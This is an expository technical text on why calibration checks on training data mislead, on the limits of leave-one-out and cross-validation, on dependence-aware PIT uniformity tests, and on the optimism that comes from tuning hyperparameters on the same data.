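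Published studies still report the training slope. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* (2026) describes a training slope of 1.005 as a sign of excellent apparent calibration. If the model was fitted by maximum likelihood, a training slope near 1 was almost guaranteed. The slope fell to 0.896 after a bootstrap correction, which estimates the optimism by refitting the model to resampled data, and to 0.846 in leave-one-out cross-validation. The drop was larger in *Clinical correlates, procedural benchmarks, and reperfusion–outcome dissociation after mechanical thrombectomy* (2026), a study of stroke patients in which two models with training slopes of 1.00 had corrected slopes of 0.56 and 0.47. That study rightly calls the 1.00 a mathematical result and advises against using either model for prediction.

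Penalizing large coefficients, as ridge regression does, makes the sum Σᵢ η̂ᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) positive, which pushes the training slope above 1. The forecasts then look too cautious on the training data, even if they are too extreme for new patients.

### Bayesian models and the double use of data

Even a well-calibrated Bayesian forecast, which allows for uncertainty in the parameters, can look badly calibrated on its own training data. In the regression example, a Bayesian analyst who knows σ and starts with a flat prior on the coefficients gets a normal forecast with variance σ²(1 + hᵢ). Its 90% intervals, which are the correct ones in the table, cover 90% of fresh outcomes but 98.8% of training outcomes. About 70% of the training PIT values fall between 0.25 and 0.75, where half of them should be.

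Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, call these posterior PIT values. The model has already learned from yᵢ when it forecasts yᵢ, which pulls the forecast towards the outcome and the PIT value towards 1/2. For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, they show that

PITᵢ = Fᵢ(θ₀) + ∇Fᵢ(θ₀)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ₀) + smaller terms

where θ₀ is the true parameter, θ̂ is its maximum-likelihood estimate from all the data, and Fᵢ(θ) is the PIT value of yᵢ under parameter θ. The first term is exactly uniform. The second depends on yᵢ through θ̂ and shrinks as the data set grows, so posterior PIT values are uniform only in the limit. How soon the limit is a good guide depends on the number of parameters. With 20 coefficients and 500 points instead of 50, the Bayesian intervals in the regression example would cover 91.3% of the training points.

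Analysts also compare whole data sets. In a posterior predictive check, they choose a statistic T, such as the mean or the largest value, and simulate many replicated data sets from the fitted model. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of replications in which T is at least as large as in the real data:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

A posterior predictive p-value near 0 or 1 suggests that the model fails to reproduce the feature of the data being checked. For a correct model, an ordinary p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 1/2. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, attribute this clustering to the "double use" of the data, first to fit the model and then to test it, and warn that the checks often miss wrong models.

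A clear case is a model that treats N observations as normal with an unknown mean θ and an assumed variance σ². With a flat prior, the posterior for θ and the predictive distribution for the mean of a replicated data set are both normal and centred on the observed sample mean. If the analyst uses the sample mean as the test statistic T, half of the replicated means exceed the observed one, so the p-value is exactly 1/2 for every data set. It would still be 1/2 if the real variance were 100 times the assumed one or if the data contained gross errors.

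The check works if the analyst chooses the sample variance instead. The variance of a replicated data set does not depend on θ, so fitting θ cannot bring it closer to the observed variance. The p-value is exactly uniform when the model is correct and very close to 0 or 1 when the assumed variance is badly wrong. Reusing the data harms the check to the extent that fitting has already matched the statistic to its observed value.

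Statisticians have proposed adjusting these p-values so that they are uniform for a correct model, at least with large samples. Tesso and Vehtari cite Moran, Blei and Ranganath, who argue that this adjustment does not necessarily help a check detect wrong models. In the example with the mean, adjustment cannot help because the p-value is 1/2 for every data set and so carries no information about whether the model is wrong.

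### Neural networks: the calibration generalization gap

A neural network that classifies images gives a probability to each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

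where nₘ of the n predictions fall in bin m.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed studying the ECE on training and test data separately. They made two claims about networks trained with cross-entropy, the log score for classification. First, the training ECE is usually close to zero, even when the network still makes many errors. Second, the gap between training and test ECE is no larger than the gap between training and test error rates. They presented both as patterns with exceptions and did not prove them.

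Their main experiments used synthetic images of cars and trucks and several network designs, including vision transformers and convolutional networks. One group of networks trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. In the case they describe most closely, a small vision transformer, both the training and the test ECE were below 0.05 early on, although the test error was above 20%. As training continued and the network memorized its images, the training ECE went to zero, while the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. This happens when a network becomes totally confident, because if it is 100% sure of every answer, the difference between its confidence and its accuracy is its error rate.

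Another vision transformer was trained on fresh images throughout, and its test ECE stayed low, so reusing images was a more likely cause of the high test ECE than the type of network.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, qualify the first claim. When they followed small networks through training on 5,000 images, the training ECE started low, rose and then fell again, so it was not close to zero throughout. They also prove what the training ECE measures once a network classifies every training image correctly. Accuracy is then 100% in every bin, and the formula reduces to

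training ECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image i. This is just the average amount by which the network falls short of certainty. As in linear regression, the forecasts look too cautious on the training data, and the only way to improve the result is to become more confident.

In their main comparison, they trained ResNet-20, a standard image network, with four optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the network's weights). They used each optimizer with both ordinary cross-entropy and a modified loss that encourages predictions to be robust to small changes in the image.

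| Optimizer | Training ECE, ordinary loss | Test ECE, ordinary loss | Training ECE, modified loss | Test ECE, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

With the ordinary loss, SAM had the highest training ECE and the lowest test ECE. For all four optimizers, the modified loss raised the training ECE and lowered the test ECE. So for each optimizer, anyone who chose between the two losses by training ECE would have picked the network with the higher test ECE. The second claim from 2022 holds here by a wide margin, since the test error was between 15% and 25%. However, Morosini and colleagues took the test results from the training step that did best on validation images, and performance got worse after that, so the gap at the end of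 training was probably larger.

A forecast can also look badly calibrated on its own training data. Morosini and colleagues trained networks with squared error on the raw outputs, so the ideal output was 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Softmax converts those outputs to a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 23%, for the correct class. A network that reached this ideal would classify every training image correctly with 23% confidence, giving a training ECE of 0.77. This happens because squared error is applied to the outputs before they are converted to probabilities. The paper instead attributes it to squared error not being a proper scoring rule, but squared error on the probabilities themselves (the Brier score) is proper.

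*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) studies calibration in binary classification. It measures calibration error without bins, by how strongly the residuals yᵢ − pᵢ can correlate with a smooth function of the forecasts. These residuals also make up the gradient that training tries to bring to zero, so successful training tends to produce good calibration on the training data, much as the score equations do in logistic regression. The calibration error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the model's flexibility. This bound can be useful for gradient-boosted trees and other methods with limited complexity, but if a network can fit arbitrary labels, the flexibility term stays large however small the training error is.

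Calibration also seems to depend on how many times a model is trained on each example. Reviewing earlier work, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that large models trained on their data only once are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning, which usually repeats a smaller data set, tends to make their calibration worse.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base language models, which have only learned to predict the next piece of text, can be well calibrated. They asked models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This confidence matched accuracy well when the models gave short answers or single sentences. Their proposed explanation is that if a model were right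 only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss on new text, and training should already have made that adjustment. This argument no longer applies when a model trains on the same examples until its training loss stops reflecting its loss on new text. Calibration was also poor after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning and when the models reasoned step by step, so repeated data cannot be the only cause of miscalibration.

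### When training data give an honest answer

A check on the training data is reliable if no single example has much influence on the fitted model. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *What You See is What You Get*. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the probability of any result of the training by at most δ. Then the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most δ between training data and new data. Coverage is such an average, so if δ is 0.05, then, averaged over training sets, coverage on the training data is within five percentage points of coverage on new data. The forecasts may still be badly calibrated, but a check on the training data will detect this.

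Differentially private training has this property. It limits the influence of each example and adds random noise, originally to protect the people in the data. A parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, and in the simplest case

δ = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

Guaranteeing that coverage on the training data and on new cases differs by at most five points requires ε of about 0.1, which means adding a lot of noise and usually losing accuracy. At ε = 1, the guarantee only limits the difference to 46 points. The actual difference may be much smaller, but an analyst who sees 90% coverage on the training data could not use the guarantee alone to rule out 50% coverage on new cases.

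## Does cross-validation solve the problem?

Noisy training limits how much any one example can influence its own forecast. Cross-validation removes that influence, because the forecast for yᵢ comes from a model fitted without yᵢ. This fixes the failure on training points, in interpolation as well as regression. But the forecasts come from models that won't be used afterwards, and those models share most of their training data. Both facts can mislead an evaluator even when nobody has tuned any settings.

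### What leaving a point out repairs

In least-squares regression, the LOO residual at point i is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage. Its variance is therefore

σ²(1 − hᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)² = σ²/(1 − hᵢ)

In the earlier example with 50 points, 20 coefficients and leverages of 0.4, the variance of the left-out residuals is 1.67σ², compared with 0.6σ² for the training residuals. The plug-in 90% intervals, which ignore the error in the coefficients, cover 96.6% of the training points but only 79.7% of the left-out points. These intervals also cover about 80% of outcomes at new inputs if the predictors are normally distributed. The correct intervals, which looked far too wide on the training data, cover exactly 90% of left-out points on average.

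Gaussian-process interpolation has a similar shortcut. Let Q = K⁻¹ be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the observed outputs. As a function of yᵢ alone, the log density of the data is a constant plus

−½ Qᵢᵢ yᵢ² − yᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Qᵢⱼ yⱼ

This is the log density of a normal distribution with variance 1/Qᵢᵢ and mean −Σⱼ≠ᵢ Qᵢⱼ yⱼ / Qᵢᵢ, which is the forecast of yᵢ from the other runs. Writing m₋ᵢ and s₋ᵢ for its mean and standard deviation, we get

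yᵢ − m₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

s₋ᵢ²(xᵢ) = 1 / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

One matrix inversion gives all n LOO forecasts, provided the hyperparameters stay fixed. None of these forecasts has zero variance, so coverage on the observed runs is no longer guaranteed to be 100%.

*Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) also derives the covariances between the errors. If the function came from the Gaussian process, the correlation between errors i and j would be Qᵢⱼ/√(Qᵢᵢ Qⱼⱼ). With only two runs, one length scale apart under the squared-exponential kernel used earlier, this correlation is −0.61. So if the first output is higher than predicted from the second, the second is usually lower than predicted from the first.

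Most Bayesian models have no closed formula, and fitting them n times is slow. Analysts usually draw parameters from the posterior given all the data, then weight each draw in inverse proportion to the probability it gives to yᵢ. The weighting undoes the influence of yᵢ, but it becomes unreliable when yᵢ has changed the posterior a lot. The analyst then has to refit the model without yᵢ.

### The models being scored are not the one in use

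Cross-validation tends to overestimate the error of the full-data regression, because it fits the model for each forecast to fewer points. With normally distributed predictors, the regression's expected squared error at a new input is 1.69σ² when it is fitted to all 50 points. The error rises to 1.71σ² with 49 points, as in LOO, to 1.83σ² with 45, as in tenfold cross-validation, and to 2.05σ² with 40, as in fivefold.

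In interpolation, removing even one run can matter a lot. Suppose the true function is f(x) = 1.5x², and an engineer knows that f(0) = 0, has run a simulation at x = 1, 2, …, 20, and uses the kernel k(x, x′) = min(x, x′). The forecast mean is then a straight line between neighbouring runs. In a gap of length L, the forecast variance at distance t from the left end is t(L − t)/L.

With all the runs included, every gap has length 1. The forecast is worst at the middle of a gap, where the line is 0.375 too high and the standard deviation is 0.5. The error is at most 0.75 standard deviations, so the 90% intervals contain the true value at every input from 0 to 20.

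Leaving out a run opens a gap of length 2. At the missing run, the line is now 1.5 too high and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the error is 2.12 standard deviations, which is outside the 90% interval. At x = 20 the forecast is an extrapolation, and it misses by far more. Leave-one-out coverage is 0 out of 20, while the model the engineer will use has 100% coverage.

The regular spacing of the grid causes this discrepancy. If the engineer had drawn the inputs at random from the design measure, the surroundings of a left-out run would have the same distribution as those of a fresh input, except for having one fewer run. Pion and Vazquez assume such random inputs, and suggest reweighting the LOO errors when the inputs follow some other distribution. Reweighting would not help here, because the grid already covers the range evenly.

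### Ten measurements of one quantity

With random data, leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) can be accurate on average and still provide no information about the particular model it is supposed to check. The simplest case can be worked out exactly.

An analyst has ten measurements of an unknown quantity θ. Each has an independent normal error with variance 1, which the analyst knows. With a flat prior on θ, the forecast for the next measurement is normal, with the sample mean ȳ as its mean and a variance of 1 + 1/10. The 90% interval is ȳ ± 1.725. It covers 90% of new measurements on average over data sets, but for any one data set, coverage depends on the error d = ȳ − θ:

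c(d) = Φ(1.725 − d) + Φ(1.725 + d) − 1

| Size of the error in the sample mean | Coverage of the 90% interval | Data sets with an error at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 86.0% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 79.1% | 0.4% |

Now leave out yᵢ and forecast it from the mean of the other nine. The LOO residual is

yᵢ − ȳ₋ᵢ = (n/(n − 1)) (yᵢ − ȳ) = (10/9)(yᵢ − ȳ)

These residuals sum to zero and depend only on deviations from the sample mean. For normal data, those deviations are independent of the sample mean, and hence of d. LOO coverage, LOO PIT values and LOO scores are all computed from the residuals, so they are also independent of d.

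For example, adding 0.6 to all ten measurements raises the sample mean by 0.6 but leaves every deviation from it unchanged. If the sample mean originally equaled the true mean, this shift lowers true coverage from 91.5% to 86.0%, yet every leave-one-out result stays the same.

The problem remains when the analyst has to estimate the variance. The interval is then ȳ ± 1.833 × 1.049 × s, where s is the sample standard deviation. If ȳ is exactly right, coverage is 94.5% when s equals the true value of 1, but 82.2% when s is 0.7, and s is that low or lower in about 12% of data sets. The LOO check can't detect this either, because shrinking every deviation by 30% shrinks the residuals and the estimated standard deviations by the same proportion, so the standardized LOO errors don't change.

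LOO is still useful here for detecting a wrong model. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 1.5, the 90% intervals cover only about 73% of left-out measurements on average. But LOO does not detect when a correct model has been fitted to an unrepresentative sample.

### What cross-validation estimates

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) proves a general version of this for linear regression with normal noise of constant variance. Its two targets are the post-data and training-averaged prediction errors, measured by squared error instead of coverage.

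The proof uses the fact that adding any linear function of the predictors to the outcomes leaves the cross-validation errors unchanged, so these errors depend only on the least-squares residuals. The true error of the fitted model depends on its coefficients. For given inputs, least-squares coefficients and residuals are independent, so the cross-validated error and the true error are also independent. The example with ten measurements is the special case in which the only coefficient is an intercept.

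Suppose two laboratories use the same inputs but get different random outcomes. Bates and colleagues conclude that the first laboratory has no reason to prefer its own cross-validation result to the second's when estimating the error of its own model.

The inputs also differ between data sets, which could make the two errors correlated. But this correlation tends to zero when the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of points. The same is true of several other estimates of error, including the bootstrap and Mallows' Cp, a formula that corrects the training error for the number of coefficients.

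This matters less with more data. With 1,000 measurements instead of ten, an equally unlucky sample mean would be off by 0.06, and coverage would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. When there are few parameters and many points, the fitted models are nearly the same, and so are the two targets. The result is also specific to linear models. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validated error and the true error of the fitted model, and cross-validation estimated the average error only slightly better than the fitted model's error.

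### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Evaluators usually want a margin of uncertainty around a cross-validated error. For a 90% interval, they typically divide the standard deviation of the n individual errors by √n and multiply by 1.645. Putting a binomial margin around LOO coverage is much the same calculation. Both methods assume that the errors are independent.

They are not, because errors in one fold come from the same fitted model, and models for different folds share most of their training data. With K folds, the variance of the average error is

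(1/n) [a₁ + (n/K − 1) a₂ + (n − n/K) a₃]

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual recipe keeps only a₁. As Bates and colleagues note, a₂ and a₃ are typically positive, so the intervals come out too narrow.

Their main example has 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, only four of which matter, and uses logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. The usual method underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. An average correlation of only 0.019 between the 90 errors is enough to cause this discrepancy, because small correlations add up across 4,005 pairs.

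In their other simulations with logistic and sparse linear regression, the usual intervals missed the fitted model's error between 14% and 30% of the time. For ordinary least squares with 20 predictors, coverage was poor with fewer than about 400 observations.

Better intervals need more than one round of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of the variance exists from a single run. Their own method sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the rest, and compares the result with the average error on the fold set aside. The squared difference between the two overstates the error of cross-validation, because the held-out average is noisy as well. Subtracting that noise corrects for it:

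E[(CV − Err)²] = E[(CV − ē)²] − E[(ē − Err)²]

Here CV is the cross-validated error, ē is the average error on the held-out fold, and Err is the true error of the model fitted to the remaining data. The method averages both terms on the right over all folds and many random divisions of the data. In the same simulations, the resulting intervals missed 5% to 13% of the time and were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the usual ones. The method requires a lot of computation, since 200 random divisions into ten folds take about 20,000 model fits. Bates and colleagues call it nested cross-validation, but other authors use that name for a way of evaluating models with tuned settings.

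Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, repeated the comparison for models of survival time, measuring how often a model correctly ranks two patients by risk. In six simulated settings, the usual 90% intervals missed between 14% and 36% of the time, and the nested ones between 6% and 13%. The rates were 17% and 10% on data from a colon cancer trial, and 21% and 11% on cancer gene-expression data.

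### Why LOO PIT values are too uniform

Dependence can have the opposite effect on a PIT check, making a model look better calibrated than it would if the errors were independent. In the example with ten measurements, any two standardized LOO errors have a correlation of −1/9. Because the errors add up to zero, they can't all be high or all be low. Their PIT histogram therefore tends to tilt less than a histogram of independent values, and the KS distance tends to be smaller. The squared errors, however, have a positive correlation of (−1/9)², so their average varies more than it would under independence, and a confidence interval that assumes independence can be too narrow.

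Tesso and Vehtari study the dependence for general models with parameters θ. Let fᵢ be the gradient of the i-th PIT value with respect to the parameters, evaluated at their true value θ₀, and let I be the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameters. For a correct model, they derive

Cov(PITᵢ, PITⱼ) ≈ (1/n) fᵢᵀ I(θ₀)⁻¹ fⱼ

This formula holds fixed the PIT values that the true parameters would give, so it captures only part of the dependence, the part due to the shift common to all the forecasts, which rely on nearly the same parameter estimate. In the example with the sample mean, the common shift contributes 1/n to the covariance of two deviations yᵢ − ȳ and yⱼ − ȳ. But each measurement also enters the mean used for the other, which contributes −1/n twice, so the total is −1/n. So the formula is a better guide to the strength of the dependence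 than to its sign.

The effect is stronger when the model is more complex relative to the amount of data. With p parameters, the matrix of these covariances has rank at most p, so the common shift can move the n PIT values in only p independent directions. The shift leaves most of the variation unaffected when p is small compared with n, but it affects a large part of it in a flexible model. For Bayesian models, whose priors constrain the parameters, Tesso and Vehtari replace p with an effective number of parameters estimated from LOO.

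They conclude that the dependence vanishes as n grows if the complexity stays fixed. This is right for any single pair of PIT values, but the number of pairs grows as n². In the sample-mean example, the share of LOO PIT values below one half has a standard deviation about 40% lower than it would for independent values, whether there are 10 measurements or 10,000, so a larger sample does not make the usual KS test valid.

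Tesso and Vehtari measured the effect on the KS test in simulations. Each outcome was the sum of a smooth curve, an effect for one of 50 groups, and normal noise. Each group had 5, 10 or 15 observations. The fitted model had the same structure and represented the curve as a combination of 6 to 48 simpler curves, called spline functions. In each of six settings, they simulated 5,000 data sets and applied a KS test at the 5% level to the LOO PIT values.

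The test should have rejected the correct model in about 250 of the 5,000 trials. It did so in 0 to 10 trials, or at most 0.2%. With 12 spline functions, increasing the data from 5 to 15 observations per group raised the rejection rate only from 0% to 0.1%.

Passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that a model is correct. The threshold is far above the KS distances that a correct model produces, so wrong models can easily pass too. A rejection, however, is stronger evidence against the model than the stated 5% level implies.

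### Tests that allow for the dependence

Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that compute a p-value for each PIT value separately and then combine them. In the test they recommend by default, POT-C, the analyst sorts the n PIT values. If they are independent and uniform, the i-th smallest follows a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, and its p-value shows how far into either tail of that distribution it falls. PRIT-C is a counterpart for discrete values and uses the binomial distribution. PIET-C converts each PIT value u into an outcome of some reference distribution and asks how extreme that outcome is. The choice of reference distribution cancels out, leaving

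p = 2 min(u, 1 − u)

so PIET-C depends only on how close the PIT values come to 0 or 1.

To combine the p-values, the tests compute

T = (1/n) Σᵢ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

and convert T to an overall p-value of 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. If a single p-value is uniform, its tangent follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a few extreme terms dominate the average. For example, one p-value of 0.0001 among 100 adds about 32 to T. If the other terms roughly cancel, the overall p-value is 0.01. Correlation between the terms has little effect on the far tail of such an average, so the analyst does not need to know what the correlations are.

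| Test on LOO PIT values | Rejections of the correct model, six settings (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| KS | 0% to 0.2% |
| PRIT-C | 0.1% to 4.2% |
| POT-C | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| PIET-C | 4.7% to 5.2% |

Only PIET-C's rejection rate stays close to 5% throughout. POT-C and PRIT-C combine their p-values in a way that tolerates dependence, but the formula for each p-value assumes independent data. When the model is complex, the sorted PIT values vary less than they would under the beta distribution, and POT-C rejects too rarely. Its lowest rejection rate was 0.4%, in the setting with 5 observations per group.

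A useful test must also reject wrong models. Tesso and Vehtari fitted a model with normal noise to 250 observations whose noise was not normal. When the noise had heavy tails, PIET-C was much more likely to detect the problem than the earlier methods in their comparison. The new tests also did well on skewed noise. But when the noise had lighter tails than the normal distribution, the power of all the new tests fell to zero.

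For PIET-C, the formula for p explains the failure. If the forecasts are underconfident and put too much probability in the tails, few PIT values come near 0 or 1, so the individual p-values are larger than they should be and T goes down instead of up. An evaluator worried about this has to check the PIT histogram for a hump in the middle or use another test.

A faster check leaves no points out. The analyst draws one set of parameters at random from the posterior and computes every PIT value from it. The randomness of the draw offsets the effect of reusing the data, at least in large samples, and a uniformity test on these values rejected the correct model in 4.4% to 6.0% of trials. But the result can change with the draw. Tesso and Vehtari suggest starting with this check and going on to LOO only if the model passes.

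The usual KS test can also reject too often. *LOO-PIT* (Nguyen, Bonici and colleagues, 2024) applied it to simulated measurements of how galaxies cluster at different distances, which are strongly correlated whatever model the analyst fits. With the standard critical values, the test rejected too often because the 132 LOO PIT values varied about as much as 30 independent ones would. The KS distance needed for significance at the 5% level is 0.12 for 132 independent values and 0.24 for 30.

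Nguyen and colleagues also overfitted their model on purpose, with extra terms to absorb features of no interest, so the PIT histogram had a hump even when nothing was wrong. They therefore simulated 1,000 data sets without the contamination they were looking for, repeated the whole analysis on each, and used the resulting KS distances as the reference. This works whether the dependence makes the test reject too often or too rarely, but it requires a trustworthy simulator and many repetitions of the analysis.

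### Leave-one-out beside an independent test

Pion and Vazquez compared the two kinds of evaluation on the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test function with two inputs. They fitted Gaussian processes with many randomly chosen hyperparameters and plotted the KS distance of each against its typical prediction error, first using LOO on the 150 observed points and then using 1,500 independent test points. The hyperparameters chosen by maximum likelihood gave accurate but poorly calibrated forecasts. Two recalibration methods improved calibration on the test points without reducing accuracy.

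Only the test panel is good evidence that the recalibration worked. Both methods adjust the forecasts to fit the standardized LOO errors, so checking them against the same errors would be like scoring a model on its training data. Pion and Vazquez warn that data reuse and dependence bias cross-validated coverage, and that a cross-validated KS distance can be misleading. They recommend an independent test design, a proper sample split or cross-fitting for post-data calibration.

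Their recalibration still relies on LOO errors as a stand-in for errors at fresh inputs. They call this a working assumption, plausible when removing one run barely changes the fit. In a further experiment with 40 runs of the Goldstein–Price function, repeated 100 times, the average KS distance on 4,000 test points was 0.16 for the original forecasts and 0.12 for a conformal method that builds its forecasts from the ranks of the LOO errors. Even 40 independent errors would give an average KS distance of about 0.13, because the sample is small. By that rough measure, the LOO errors were about as informative as fresh ones, although the same runs had also been used to choose the hyperparameters. Coverage of the 90% intervals rose only from 85% to 87%.

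## What if the model's settings were chosen on the same data?

Cross-validation keeps each outcome out of its own forecast only if the analyst fixed the hyperparameters beforehand. Usually the analyst has tried many settings and kept those with the best cross-validated score. Every outcome has then influenced the choice of the model that forecasts it, so the best score overstates how well that model forecasts new data.

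### The best of many scores is partly luck

Suppose an engineer compares 20 settings of a Gaussian process that are all equally good. Each has a true average CRPS of 0.30 on new inputs, and each cross-validated score differs from 0.30 by an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.01. Any one of these scores is right on average. But the engineer picks the lowest, and the smallest of 20 independent standard normal numbers averages −1.87, so the winner's expected score is

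0.30 − 1.87 × 0.01 ≈ 0.281

On new inputs the chosen model will still score 0.30.

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and is smaller when the settings are similar. An output that is hard to forecast with one length scale is usually hard to forecast with a slightly longer one, and errors that all settings share do not favour any of them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with uncorrelated errors.

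| Settings tried | Winner's expected score, independent errors | Winner's expected score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.288 | 0.296 |
| 20 | 0.281 | 0.294 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.292 |
| 1,000 | 0.268 | 0.290 |

When the settings' true scores differ, tuning helps, but by less than it appears to. If the 20 true scores are normally distributed with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.01, and the errors are independent as before, the selected setting has an average cross-validated score of 0.274 and an average true score of 0.287. About half of the apparent improvement over the mean of 0.30 is therefore luck.

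In 2006, Varma and Simon demonstrated the bias on simulated data in which two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than chance. When they tuned classifiers to minimize the cross-validated error, that error came out well below 50%, while the error on independent test data stayed at chance level. Similarly, if 20 classifiers guess independently at random on 40 cases, the lowest of their error rates averages about 35%.

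*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) extends the argument from settings such as length scales and penalties to choices made while preparing the data. It also distinguishes comparing settings by resampling from comparing them by training error, and calls the second a more extreme and direct form of the same problem.

### Does tuning lead to worse choices?

A search over settings can produce an optimistic score, which does no harm to the model, but it can also replace a good setting with a worse one that happened to score better. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measure the two effects separately. They call the gap between the winner's true error and its validation error "meta-overfitting". "Overtuning" is the difference between the winner's true error and the lowest true error of any setting that had the best validation score at some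 point in the search. For example, if three settings hold the best validation score in turn and have true errors of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.17, the overtuning is 0.02, which is 40% of the 0.05 reduction in true error that the search had achieved.

Schneider and colleagues recount that Cawley and Talbot showed this effect in 2010 on synthetic data, where validation performance could keep improving while test performance got worse. Their evidence from real data was more limited. A flexible kernel seemed to overfit the validation data more than a simple one did.

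Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which the search barely improved on the first setting. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and in about 10% the search ended with a setting worse than the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had severe overtuning in more than 15% of runs.

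Reusing data many times is not always harmful. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of Kaggle competitions in which Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though contestants had repeatedly tested their models on the same public test set.

### When tuning settles the check in advance

In Gaussian-process interpolation, tuning can fix the result of a calibration check before anyone runs it. Engineers usually multiply the kernel by a scale σ² that they estimate from the data. This leaves the forecast means unchanged and multiplies every variance by σ². Let rᵢ be the LOO error at run i, divided by its standard deviation when σ = 1. As a function of σ, the average LOO log score is a constant plus

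½ log σ² + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²/(2σ²)

which is smallest at

σ² = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²

After tuning, the standardized errors are rᵢ/σ, and their mean square is exactly 1. A calibrated model should have a mean square of 1, but here every function and kernel gives this value.

Tuning a model on the same data used to check it can be misleading, as the earlier example with f(x) = 1.5x² and runs at x = 1, 2, …, 20 shows. With σ = 1, the intervals always contained the true value, but LOO coverage was zero because 19 left-out runs were 2.12 standard deviations from their predictions and the last was 58.5 away. Tuning by the LOO log score therefore gives σ = 13.2. The model then passes both checks, since 19 of the 20 left-out outputs fall inside their 90% intervals and the mean square of the standardized errors is 1. But midway between two runs, the interval extends 10.9 on either side of the prediction, while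 the actual error is 0.375.

Some methods tune for coverage directly. Pion and Vazquez describe one by Acharki and colleagues that adjusts the hyperparameters until LOO coverage matches the target. This may well improve the intervals, but LOO coverage is then no longer an independent check on them, because the tuning made it match the target.

Choosing hyperparameters from the data can make both the forecasts and their evaluation less reliable. Pion and Vazquez cite a proof by Hadji and Szabó that, for a large class of functions, a model using the squared-exponential kernel loses coverage when its length scale is chosen by maximum likelihood. The coverage of its uncertainty region for the whole function tends to zero as data accumulate. Widening the regions can restore coverage under extra assumptions.

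### Nested cross-validation

The standard remedy is to treat tuning as part of fitting and repeat it inside every fold. This is what most authors mean by nested cross-validation. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. On the other four fifths of the data, run ordinary fivefold cross-validation for all 20 settings and pick the best.
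3. Refit the model with that setting on the whole four fifths.
4. Forecast the outer fold and record the scores.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average.

In the example with 20 equally good settings, the average outer score is 0.30, as it should be (ignoring the small loss from fitting to less data). Luck in the inner folds still affects which setting is chosen, but it does not carry over to the outer fold. Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removed most of the bias in their simulations.

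Tuning may well select a different setting in each of the five outer folds. This is acceptable because the result estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and fitting performs. To get the final model, the analyst runs the same tuning once more on all the data. That model has no outer score of its own, so the earlier points about averages over training sets apply here too.

The evaluation takes 505 model fits, and the final model takes another 101. For Gaussian processes, nesting also rules out the leave-one-out shortcut, because the shortcut needs fixed hyperparameters. An engineer with 40 runs has to estimate the hyperparameters 40 times, each time leaving out the run being forecast.

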